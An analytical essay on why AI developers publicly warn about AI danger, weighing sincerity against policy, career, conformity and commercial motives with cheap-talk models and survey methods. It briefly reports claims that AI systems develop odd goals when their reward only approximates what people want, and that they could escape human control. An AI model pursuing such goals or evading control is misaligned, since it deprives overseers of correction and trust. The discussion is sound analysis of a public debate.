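# How to Tell Why AI Researchers and Developers Issue Public Warnings About AI

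## The warnings and the explanations offered for them

Many people who build artificial intelligence say publicly that it could be catastrophic. A cautionary statement is a public claim, by someone who works on AI, that AI poses serious danger or that somebody should slow, restrict or supervise it. Chief executives, academics and junior engineers have made such statements, as have people who quit their jobs to speak. Some observers take the speakers at their word, while others suspect that they want a new law, a better job, the approval of colleagues or a higher share price. This disagreement matters because a legislator who thinks a warning is advertising will probably vote differently from one who thinks it is sincere.

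### The dispute of September and October 2026

The argument about motives intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reported that over the next day and a half, Anthropic's head of alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend) agreed in public that AI could kill humanity and put the odds for the coming decade above 10%. Politicians of both parties called the risks alarming. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the labs to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk broadly backed him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

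In a 27 September story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, the Associated Press asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings. The reporter suggested political influence before the American midterm elections and money from the companies' expected share listings. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

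Axios offered a more mundane explanation for the gap between insiders and everyone else. Staff at the labs use new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months ahead, so they may be warning about something outsiders cannot yet observe. Outsiders cannot check this. As Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* bluntly put it, they have to wonder whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, or "Maybe both?"

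### Earlier warnings and the same suspicion

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it, but held back the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated phishing. OpenAI then carried out a staged release, publishing progressively larger models so that people had time to study the effects of each. It released a model with 124 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November, when OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

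Many academic researchers at the time thought the stated danger was overblown or disingenuous, and some asked whether the episode was a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had given a few news outlets access to a demonstration while withholding the model, which probably added to the suspicion. By March 2019, the accusation of "hype-generation" was familiar enough that KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed it alongside the model's technical merits.

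The people involved still disagree about why OpenAI was cautious over GPT-2. In 2025 the company explained its caution as practice for a world in which human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about the release and later headed policy research there, replied that none of the caution was based on that idea. If a company and its former policy lead disagree about the reason for a warning six years later, an outsider is unlikely to work it out from the text.

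On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The same day the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

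The sharpest exchange before 2026 came in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had signed the GPT-2 announcement, gave a talk at a conference in Berkeley and published it as an essay. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared AI systems to creatures in a dark room that many people would prefer to see as a pile of clothes on a chair. He called himself an optimist about the technology but also "deeply afraid", because systems develop odd goals when their training reward only approximates what people want, and because they had begun to write parts of the code that trains their successors. He wanted the public to hear about these worries and to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

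David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's lead on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

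### Who explains the warnings how

The most common suspicion in 2026 was that people issued warnings for financial gain, and Andrew Ng had held it longest. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and now runs the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. In October 2023 he told an Australian newspaper that the largest technology firms were spreading the idea of extinction in the hope of strict regulation, according to Business Insider. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his later Halloween letter in The Batch, lists more incentives. It says large companies want governments to burden their competitors, including those who publish models that anyone can download, and entrepreneurs want to impress investors by implying that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. The letter adds that fear attracts attention easily, lets speakers present themselves as saviours whose own products are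 safe, and creates customers for firms that sell help with compliance.

Ng repeated the charge more briefly at a conference in New Delhi on 22 October 2026, naming publicity, investors and regulatory capture as the motives. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) quotes him calling the extinction claim ridiculous because "technology just doesn't work that way". It also reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of stock market debuts.

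Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, described to the Associated Press how that marketing might work. A large lab that presents itself as the safest bet attracts investors, as well as the chipmakers and cloud companies whose computing power it needs. Smaller rivals then struggle to grow. Rolfes called this a wall or a moat and said the companies were "using the safety as the reason". The marketing he described would not require a new law, unlike what Sacks alleged in 2025.

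Other critics are more concerned that the warnings distract from other dangers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction lowers the priority of dangers that already exist, such as military AI that people use to kill. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that AI companies' effect on the environment is the greater threat, and that doom stories win press coverage and impress investors.

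Sacks's criticism had changed by September 2026, when he told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic", that political actors gain from fear in an election season, and that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. He said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or let someone else lead. Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of having a clever plan, but his newer charge is closer to inconsistency, which would apply even if Amodei sincerely believes his warnings.

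Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to neither side. He left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought AI was advancing faster than companies could control it, and he still thinks so. Yet he told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will" that has built up. Consistent with this reading, Conrad Stosz, who previously led the US government's centre for testing AI models, said the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre and proposed to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators.

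The alternative to all of these explanations is that the speakers mean what they say. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote after the Sacks exchange that people like Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", a judgement he based on long experience of corporate talk. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, tries to prove it by arguing that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies (he cites a 2013 strategy discussion in which Amodei took part), and that the warnings would be a very stupid corporate plot.

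Alexander's evidence seems strong against the claim that company leaders invented the danger to sell shares. It is weaker against the narrower suspicion that they believe in the danger and also choose when to raise it. A record from 2013 cannot explain why the warnings became so much louder in the autumn of 2026, although a run of security incidents at the labs might.

The people who explain the warnings away also have interests. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of open source, which rules on powerful models could restrict. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "made up" in October, sells the chips that AI companies train on. Yann LeCun, the former Meta scientist who considers takeover fears overblown, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he names centralised control of AI as the biggest danger, a view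 one would also expect from a smaller competitor. These interests don't prove them wrong, but if an interest is a reason to discount a warning, it is also a reason to discount reassurance.

### Five explanations

Most of these positions combine a few simpler ideas. For example, a hypothetical head of safety at a large lab might say, "Systems like ours could escape human control within a few years, and nobody should release them without outside testing." She could have come to say this in any of five ways.

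- A sincere report matches the speaker's own belief and would be the same whoever was listening. She has seen test results that frighten her, and she would say these words to a senator, an investor or her sister.
- Policy-motivated signalling means choosing what to say, and how strongly, for its effect on laws, regulators or public opinion. Her honest estimate is "five to thirty years", but a committee votes next week and thirty years would not move it.
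- Career concerns are at work when someone shapes statements to affect how present or future employers, funders and colleagues judge them. She would like to run a research institute one day, and the institutes she has in mind hire people who take the danger seriously.
- Conformity means moving one's public statement towards what one's group approves of, whatever one believes. Everyone on her team talks this way, and she would rather not be the odd one out.
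- Industry capture covers statements that the commercial interest of AI companies has shaped, or that someone makes in order to serve it. Her employer can afford outside testing and its smaller rivals cannot. The term also takes in an academic whose views have drifted towards those of the companies that fund her laboratory.

Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture", which is narrower than industry capture. It means that regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A warning that only raises a share price is industry capture but not regulatory capture.

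The definition of a sincere report is stricter than everyday usage. The speaker must believe in the danger and describe it consistently to every audience, so someone who believes in it but exaggerates it for Congress or plays it down for investors does not qualify. Albergotti's "aren't faking it" is only about belief. Policy-motivated signalling need not be selfish. A speaker who overstates a risk to win a law that she thinks will save lives is still signalling. If her employer lobbied for that law because it hurts rivals, industry capture may also be involved.

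Conformity gets the least attention in the 2026 dispute, which is a little odd given how the insiders live. Axios described an Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and then spends nights and weekends with like-minded people discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humanity. A group like that can change what its members say, and it can also change what they believe. If their beliefs change, they are no longer conforming in the sense above, because they are saying what they believe.

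### Belief, motive, benefit and truth

Much of the disagreement about these warnings comes from treating four separate questions as one: what the speaker believes, why the speaker gives the warning, who benefits from it, and whether it is true.

In his New Delhi remarks, Ng reasons that because the claim is ridiculous, a business that makes it must have an ulterior motive. But people often sincerely believe false things, so even if he is right about the technology, the speakers may not know it. According to Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a model of GPT-2's class now costs around $20 to train, and few people would call it dangerous today. That is evidence against the 2019 forecast, but very little evidence that the people who made it were dishonest.

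Rolfes argues that if the big labs profit from looking safe, then profit is why they talk about safety. But benefits can be accidental, and some commentators who stress the benefits don't infer a motive from them. Lohner (2026), in *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen* (roughly, "AI horror warnings are the ideal advertising for tech giants"), holds that the warnings are likely to benefit the companies whatever the real risk is. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answers Coxon's insistence that the warnings are no "marketing stunt" by arguing that a warning can be both alarmism and advertising, "intentional or not". Neither claim depends on what anyone at Anthropic believes, so evidence of sincerity doesn't refute either one.

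Sacks's question to Amodei reflects his view that it is senseless to build something one expects to end humanity. Clark's essay shows how someone could fear AI and still build it. He is afraid but optimistic about making the systems safe, though he says success isn't certain. One may find that reckless, but recklessness is a different accusation from insincerity and needs different evidence. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti cites, finds it hypocritical to build AI despite such fears, but grants that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried.

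Kokotajlo believes the danger is real and distrusts what the companies say about it. These views are consistent, because whether a warning is true is a separate question from whether the people giving it believe it and why they give it.

### Mixed motives, and rewards for silence

Public warnings rarely have a single motive. The GPT-2 announcement warned of misuse, suggested that governments monitor AI more systematically, and closed by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Clark said that it was time to be clear about what he thought, which sounds sincere. In the same talk, he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and argued for telling far more people about the risks. He was open about wanting to change policy. It is hard to tell from the talk whether that aim changed what he said or only influenced his decision to speak.

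Motives can also change over time. Ng's Halloween letter describes people who begin with mild remarks, receive praise and attention, and grow more alarmist. They then keep going because they want to stay consistent with what they have already said. By then they may well believe all of it. Ng concedes that the motives behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", and says he therefore prefers to argue about policies.

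Career incentives are the least predictable of these explanations because they can favor either speaking out or staying silent. A warning can make someone famous: Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and his resignation post drew 142 million views on X. But speaking freely can also be expensive. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a clause that would have stopped him from disparaging the company, which, according to Alexander, could have cost him $2 million in equity. The preamble to the 2023 extinction statement acknowledged a milder pressure to stay silent. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its remark that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and the fuller text in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* says the statement was partly meant to create "common knowledge" of how many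 experts shared those concerns. An employee who says nothing may therefore be unworried, or may be worried but unwilling to risk unvested shares.

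## Why one statement fits every motive, and what could separate them

Suppose a listener rates every warning about AI from 0 to 10, where 0 means no concern and 10 means that catastrophe is almost certain unless somebody stops the work. The hypothetical head of safety who wants outside testing might score a 6. People who disagree about her motives disagree about what that 6 consists of, and a simple way to write this down is as a sum:

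s = b + p + c + g + f

Here s is the strength of her statement and b is the strength it would have if she only reported her belief. The other terms are what each motive adds: p for the effect she wants on policy, c for her career, g for her group's influence, and f for her firm's commercial interest. A term can be negative, as c is for an employee who softens her words because she fears for her job.

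The group's pull, g, depends on how far the speaker's own view, b, is from the group's usual answer, n. If she moves a fraction w of the way from b to n, then g = w(n − b). If she already agrees with her colleagues, g is zero, however much she wants to fit in.

### One number, five unknowns

The public hears s and has to guess the rest. With one observed number and five unknowns, endless combinations fit. Here are five speakers who all say 6:

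- The sincere speaker believes 6 and says so.
- The campaigner believes 4 and adds 2 because he wants a law to pass.
- The careerist believes 4 and adds 2 because her managers promote people who take the danger seriously.
- The shareholder believes 4 and adds 2 because alarm is good for his firm.
- The conformist believes 3 in a group whose norm is 8. She moves 0.6 of the way, which adds 0.6 × (8 − 3) = 3.

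Economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same observations. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls two answers observationally equivalent if both could be true given everything one could learn from unlimited data of the kind one has. In *Identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define the idea using probability, so that two accounts are equivalent if every possible set of data is as likely under one as under the other.

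If the conformist gave a thousand more interviews to the same audience while she worked in the same group, she would score 6 in all of them. Even an unlimited number of such interviews would only make an observer more certain of the 6, without revealing anything more about its parts. This is probably one reason why people who argue by quoting the same interviews rarely settle anything.

Evidence can still rule out some answers without picking one, which Lewbel calls set identification. If the four motives never subtract anything and never add more than 3 points in total, a 6 implies that the speaker's belief is between 3 and 6. That would rule out the claim that the speaker privately sees no danger. But someone who makes that claim will not accept the 3-point limit, and we can't tell from the 6 alone whether that limit holds.

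Political scientists have a similar problem with votes. A senator might vote for a bill because voters want it, because the party wants it or because he believes in it. In *How Do Senators Vote?*, Levitt (1996) modeled each senator's choice as a weighted sum of these motives and estimated the weights from roll-call votes, even though ideology can't be observed directly. Voters' preferences got only about a quarter of the weight, the party line had some influence, and the senator's own ideology mattered most. The model could separate these motives partly because senators vote often, on many questions, and their party and their voters sometimes want different things. Someone who warns about AI may make only a handful of comparable statements in a career, all pointing the same way.

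### Cheap talk

A listener could try to get around the problem by guessing how much speakers exaggerate and subtracting it. The theory of cheap talk explains why this works badly. Talk is cheap, in the technical sense, when it costs nothing, commits nobody to anything, and nobody can check it. A prediction that AI systems could escape human control within a few years comes close. (Some speakers do pay a price for what they say, which makes their warnings costly signals and calls for a different analysis.)

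Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't, when the listener must choose an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale. The listener wants her action to match the truth, and the speaker wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. For instance, a legislator wants rules as strict as the danger warrants, and a campaigner wants them 2 points stricter.

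If the legislator took numbers at face value, a campaigner who believed 4 would say 6. Once she learned to subtract 2, he would say 8. Exact numbers can't survive this. Crawford and Sobel proved that what survives is coarse: the speaker reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof of this result and repaired them. The theorem stands.)

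The intervals can be very wide. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the thresholds for how many distinct messages a given bias allows, and *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the formula for the boundaries between them. On a scale from 0 to 10, a bias of 2 allows at most two messages, with the boundary at 1. The campaigner in effect says either "almost no danger" or "serious danger". When the legislator hears "serious danger", she knows only that he puts the danger somewhere between 1 and 10, so she responds at the midpoint, 5.5.

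The split belongs at 1 because a campaigner who believes 1 has no preference between the two statements. He wants a response of 3. "Almost no danger" gets him 0.5 and "serious danger" gets him 5.5, and both are off by 2.5. A campaigner who believes anything higher prefers to say "serious danger", so one who believes 2 and one who believes 9 give the same warning.

With a bias of half a point, three distinct messages remain, with splits at about 1.3 and 4.7. With a bias of 2.5 or more, the legislator learns nothing. Speaking in public can make this worse. In one example in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games*, a witness to the conversation increases the speaker's effective bias, which tends to reduce the number of distinct messages.

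People who accuse AI companies of fear-mongering seldom specify whether they mean a modest bias or an unlimited one. A firm with an unlimited bias wants the public as frightened as possible, whatever the truth is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that a speaker whose wishes don't depend on the truth must be indifferent between all the messages he sends. A firm that always prefers more fear can be indifferent only if every message frightens people equally, so its warnings contain no information. A firm with a small bias still conveys some information, so listeners should discount its warnings but not dismiss them.

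People seem to do roughly this in the laboratory. Chung and Harbaugh had an expert recommend one of two actions to a decision maker, who could also take neither. When the decision maker knew the expert was biased towards one action, she partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often took neither.

In the pure theory, words mean whatever the players expect them to mean, so it can't explain why speakers exaggerate in particular. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty for misreporting, which might come from a dislike of lying or a risk of getting caught. Speakers in this model nearly always claim more than they believe, and listeners expect this and correct for it. A speaker who told the literal truth would do badly, because listeners would correct her statement too and conclude that she believed less than she did. Speakers at the top of the scale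 can't exaggerate any further, so they bunch together on the strongest messages. The smaller the penalty for misreporting, the more speakers do this.

This creates an awkward case for the definition of a sincere report. Suppose everyone in a field adds 2 to the number they believe, and everyone knows it. A researcher who believes 4 says 6 so that people will understand her to mean 4. She has exaggerated, but she has not misled anyone who knows the custom.

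Casella, Kartik and colleagues, in *Communication in context*, found something like this custom in an experiment. A sender made a non-binding promise to share some of $10 with a receiver, who then decided whether to play. Senders promised $4.90 on average when they were alone and $5.90 when two of them competed for the same receiver. The amount they handed over did not rise significantly, and receivers did not expect it to. Offers of $6 under competition were about as trustworthy as offers of $5 without it, which the researchers summarised as "6 is the new 5". Similarly, a rating of 6 from an employee at a lab that competes for attention may mean something different from a 6 given by an academic, even if neither is trying to deceive anyone.

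### Changing one condition at a time

An observer can separate the motives by finding a change that affects only one of them, then tracing any resulting change in statements to that motive. Such a change is called identifying variation. Lewbel traces the idea to the economist Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Demand had shifted while supply stayed the same, so the recorded prices and quantities followed the supply curve. If both had shifted, the records would not have followed either curve.

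The same approach works on motives. People who give to charity at the door may like giving, or they may dislike refusing in person, and the donation looks the same either way. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, left flyers on some households' doorknobs with the exact time a fund-raiser would call. People who liked giving could make sure to be home, and people who felt pressured could avoid the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door. A drop in giving was concentrated among donations below $10, which suggests that many small gifts came from pressure. In the 2009 working paper, the researchers estimated that refusing felt as bad as losing $3.50 for an in-state charity and $1.40 for an out-of-state one.

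A few changes might do the work of the flyer for warnings about AI.

In an anonymous survey with a published total, managers and colleagues cannot link an answer to a person, so c and g fall to zero. The total can still influence legislators and investors, so p and f remain.

A confidential answer that influences nobody removes all four motives and leaves only b.

Leaving the firm removes a speaker's financial and career motives for warning about AI, provided that she sells her shares and takes a job where nobody cares what she thinks about AI. If she keeps her friends and her political goals, she could still be issuing warnings to win her friends' approval or advance those goals.

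Moving to a new peer group under the same employer changes n. In the table below, the new group's norm is 2.

The last change is to ask the speaker how strongly the danger justifies a specific rule that would cost the firm money, instead of asking for a general warning. This reverses the sign of f, which becomes −2 for the shareholder.

| Condition | Sincere speaker | Campaigner | Careerist | Shareholder | Conformist |
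|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Anonymous answer, total published | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Confidential answer that influences nobody | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Leaves the firm, keeps friends | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| New peer group, same employer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Proposal that would cost the firm money | 6 | 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 | 6 |

The careerist's answer to the costly proposal depends on her managers. She stays at 6 if they admire staff who put safety before profit, but drops to 2 if they punish her for it as much as they used to reward her. The conformist's answer is 3 + 0.6 × (2 − 3) = 2.4. She now says less than she believes, so moving to a new group shows that she conforms but not what she believes.

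The costly proposal relies on the principle that motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. In *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, Matsusaka (2025) looked at cases where a legislator's ideology pointed one way and citizens' preferences pointed the other. Legislators followed their ideology 72% of the time. When the two agree, we can't tell from a vote which one mattered. Matsusaka also found that legislators who could run for re-election were no more likely to vote as citizens wanted than those barred by term limits, and he found it difficult to detect an important role for re-election. This is a reason to be slightly cautious about assuming that an obvious incentive has an obvious effect.

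### Reading the table

An observer doesn't know in advance what anyone believes, so the useful evidence is who changes their answer and when. In the anonymous survey, the careerist answers 4 and the conformist answers 3 only because the example gives them different beliefs. A conformist who believed 4 and moved halfway to the norm of 8 would, like the careerist, say 6 in public and 4 anonymously.

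The sincere speaker gives the same answers in every condition, so a test can refute sincerity, and passing one supports it. Passing an easy test is only weak evidence, though. The campaigner's answers match the sincere speaker's in every condition except the confidential one. Someone could quit a lab, join a new crowd, answer anonymous surveys consistently and support rules that hurt her old employer, and still be exaggerating to get a law passed.

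Respondents to an anonymous survey may still have a reason to misreport their views, because their answers affect the published total. Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, analysed polls that a policymaker uses to set policy. In their model, everyone can answer truthfully only when the sample is small. In large polls, it is possible for centrists to answer truthfully while extremists misreport. *What's in a Poll?* (2008) reaches a related conclusion about pre-election polls, where respondents in a large electorate have an incentive to misreport so that they can influence how others vote. If these results carry over to surveys of AI researchers, the anonymous answers of respondents with the strongest views on regulation deserve the least trust.

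Separating all five speakers takes at least three tests, because two tests that each show "changed" or "didn't change" have only four possible results between them. Three can be enough if the first is a confidential answer, which picks out the sincere speaker. Among the other four, anonymity changes only what the careerist and the conformist say, and leaving the firm changes only what the careerist and the shareholder say. Leaving the firm would be a poor test of career concerns by itself, because it changes the speaker's career and commercial interest together.

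Those three tests only work for people with one motive each. Consider a speaker who believes 3 and has a bit of everything: 1 point for policy, 0.5 for her career, 0.5 for her firm, and a pull of 0.2 towards a norm of 8, which adds another 1. She also says 6 in public. She would say 4.5 anonymously, 3 in confidence, 5 after leaving, and 4.8 in a new group with a norm of 2. An observer who had all of these answers and knew both norms could recover everything:

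1. The confidential answer gives her belief, 3.
2. The norm fell by 6 points and her statement fell by 1.2, so she moves 0.2 of the way to any norm. In her old group that added 0.2 × (8 − 3) = 1.
3. Anonymity removed 1.5 points of career and conformity together. Conformity was 1, so her career was 0.5.
4. Leaving removed 1 point of career and commercial interest together, so her firm's interest was 0.5.
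5. The remaining 1 point is policy.

Five unknowns needed five observations. In practice, nobody will observe one person under all these conditions with her beliefs unchanged, so researchers have to compare different people and assume they are otherwise alike. Small errors can also be larger than the motive being measured. If her public answer is half a point too high and her anonymous answer half a point too low, the difference between them is wrong by a full point, twice the size of her career motive.

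### How the assumptions fail

Each row of the table assumes that the change affects only the motives it is supposed to affect. Lewbel points out that even randomised experiments need assumptions like this. Researchers who run them routinely assume that their measurements are correct, that people don't drop out selectively, that participants don't influence each other and that the experiment doesn't change the wider environment. Researchers who study AI warnings usually have no randomisation, so they need these assumptions and others.

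Anonymity may not remove everything that distorts a public answer. On a team of six, an employee may suspect that her manager can recognise her answer, and so still have a career motive. Someone who has repeated the group's view for years may also repeat it out of habit in an anonymous survey. Anonymity can also increase exaggeration. If a speaker exaggerates less in public because she worries about her reputation for accuracy, an anonymous survey removes that worry. In Kartik's terms, she has less to lose by misreporting. The campaigner's answer might then rise from 6 to 7. A speaker with both career and policy motives might stop exaggerating for her career but exaggerate more to influence policy. The two changes could cancel out, leaving her answer at 6, as if she were sincere.

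A confidential answer that influences nobody is even harder to arrange. If researchers publish their findings, the answers influence people, and respondents can foresee this. But if respondents believe that nobody will ever use their answers, they have little reason to think carefully about them. Casella and colleagues got around this by paying participants extra for accurate beliefs, which they could do because they soon knew how much money the senders had handed over. Researchers cannot do the same for beliefs about human extinction. This is a serious problem, because the confidential answer is the only one in the table that separates the campaigner from the sincere speaker.

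People who leave a lab probably differ from those who stay. Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of his worries, so comparing him with his former colleagues would partly measure the beliefs that made him leave. Leaving also changes what people know, since former employees no longer see unreleased models. They may still have a commercial interest if they keep their shares, and their next employer may reward alarm more than the last one did. Other events around the time of a departure can also change someone's views. One researcher resigned in September 2026 during a run of security incidents, which might have raised her estimate of the risk even if she had stayed.

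A change of peer group has similar problems. Employees often choose their teams, so someone may ask to join a safety team because she has become more worried. Her new colleagues may show her evidence she hadn't seen, which changes b, and she will probably have a new manager, which may change c. Researchers who study peer effects put much of their effort into separating these influences. The cleanest case would be a reorganisation that moved people between teams without asking them, though their new colleagues could still persuade them.

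Support for a costly proposal is a poor test of motive if the cost isn't what it seems. A large lab may support an expensive rule because it would burden competitors more, as Ng suspects. Supporting a proposal also risks little when it has no chance of passing. A sincere speaker, meanwhile, may believe the danger is a 6 but reject the rule because she thinks it would not work. Her low score would then reflect her opinion of the rule, and an observer could mistake her for the shareholder.

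Finally, all these tests assume that the other motives don't change what the speaker believes. If the shareholder comes to believe the 6 he keeps saying, he will say 6 in every condition in the table, just like the sincere speaker. To find out how he came to believe it, an observer would need a record of what he thought before he owned any shares, which is why Alexander's evidence from 2013 is more useful than another interview from 2026.

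## Collecting the record and comparing groups of speakers

Searching the news for warnings about AI and looking up each speaker's employer and shares can show who issues warnings and what they stand to gain. But it leaves out everyone who had the same interests and either reassured the public or said nothing.

### Choosing whom to study

Suppose 200 people hold senior jobs in AI, and 150 of them own shares in AI companies. Suppose also that owning shares doesn't affect what they say, so one in five people in each group publicly warns about AI.

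| | Warned | Reassured or said nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns AI shares | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Owns none | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Of the 40 people who warned, 75% own shares, but so do 75% of the people who didn't. Someone who collected only the warnings would miss this comparison and might well publish the first figure as evidence of a motive. Owners could even make up most of the warners while being less likely than non-owners to warn. If 24 owners and 16 non-owners had warned, for example, owners would be 60% of the warners, but only 16% of owners would have warned, compared with 32% of non-owners.

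Even when the size of each group is known, the comparison will be wrong if the search misses a larger share of one group's warnings. People who own a lot of AI shares often run large companies, so reporters quote them more. Suppose 30 of 150 owners and 10 of 50 other people each issued a warning, a rate of 20% in both groups. If the press picked up 24 of the owners' warnings and only 2 of the others', owners would seem four times as likely to warn (16% against 4%).

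A researcher can avoid both errors by choosing people by a rule unrelated to what they said. The list might include everyone who, on a certain date, was chief executive or head of research at one of the 50 companies with the most AI computing power. The researcher then searches the same sources for each person and records reassurance and silence as carefully as warnings.

Letting people select themselves into a sample can greatly distort the results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The audience's average answer before the event began was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but much of the gap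 probably comes from who chose to attend.

### Coding what they said

To code statements, the researcher records each one as entries on a sheet, using rules written before reading any of them. Seven entries cover most of what the tests need. The table shows these entries for Jack Clark's 2025 talk and for a remark by Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang told a New Yorker writer that AI is "no different than how microwaves work", as quoted in the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024).

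| Entry | Clark's talk | Huang's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Jack Clark, co-founder | Jensen Huang, chief executive |
| Date | October 2025 | November 2023 |
| Audience | A conference in Berkeley, then general readers | A magazine writer and his readers |
| Strength of claim | Warns, perhaps of catastrophe | Reassures |
| What the speaker asks for | A duty on AI companies to publish data on harms | Nothing |
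| Financial stake | A founder's interest in an AI company | Runs a company that sells chips to AI developers |
| Employer | Anthropic | Nvidia |

It helps if one person codes the strength of the claim without seeing the speaker's name, and another codes the speaker's financial stake. Otherwise a coder who distrusts Anthropic may read more alarm into Clark's words than into the same words from a professor.

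Strength is the entry on which coders are most likely to disagree. One careful reader might file Clark's mixture of optimism and fear under catastrophe, and another under some lesser danger. So two people should code the same statements separately and compare their answers. The percentage of matches makes them look better than they are, because some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

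κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 statements and decide whether each one warns of catastrophe. Kappa measures their agreement. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
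| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 35 + 45 = 80 of the 100 statements, so observed agreement is 0.80. The first coder says yes to 50% of the statements and the second to 40%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the statements and both say no to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. The first coder found 15 warnings of catastrophe that the second did not, while the second found only 5 that the first did not. This suggests that they read the rule differently and should rewrite it.

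The correction matters most when the thing one is looking for is rare, as warnings of catastrophe probably are in any sample that includes silent people. Suppose each coder finds 10 such warnings in 100 statements but they have only 2 in common. They both say no to 82 statements, so they agree 84% of the time, which sounds better than before. But chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.11. (A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, since two people with the same prejudice will agree very well.)

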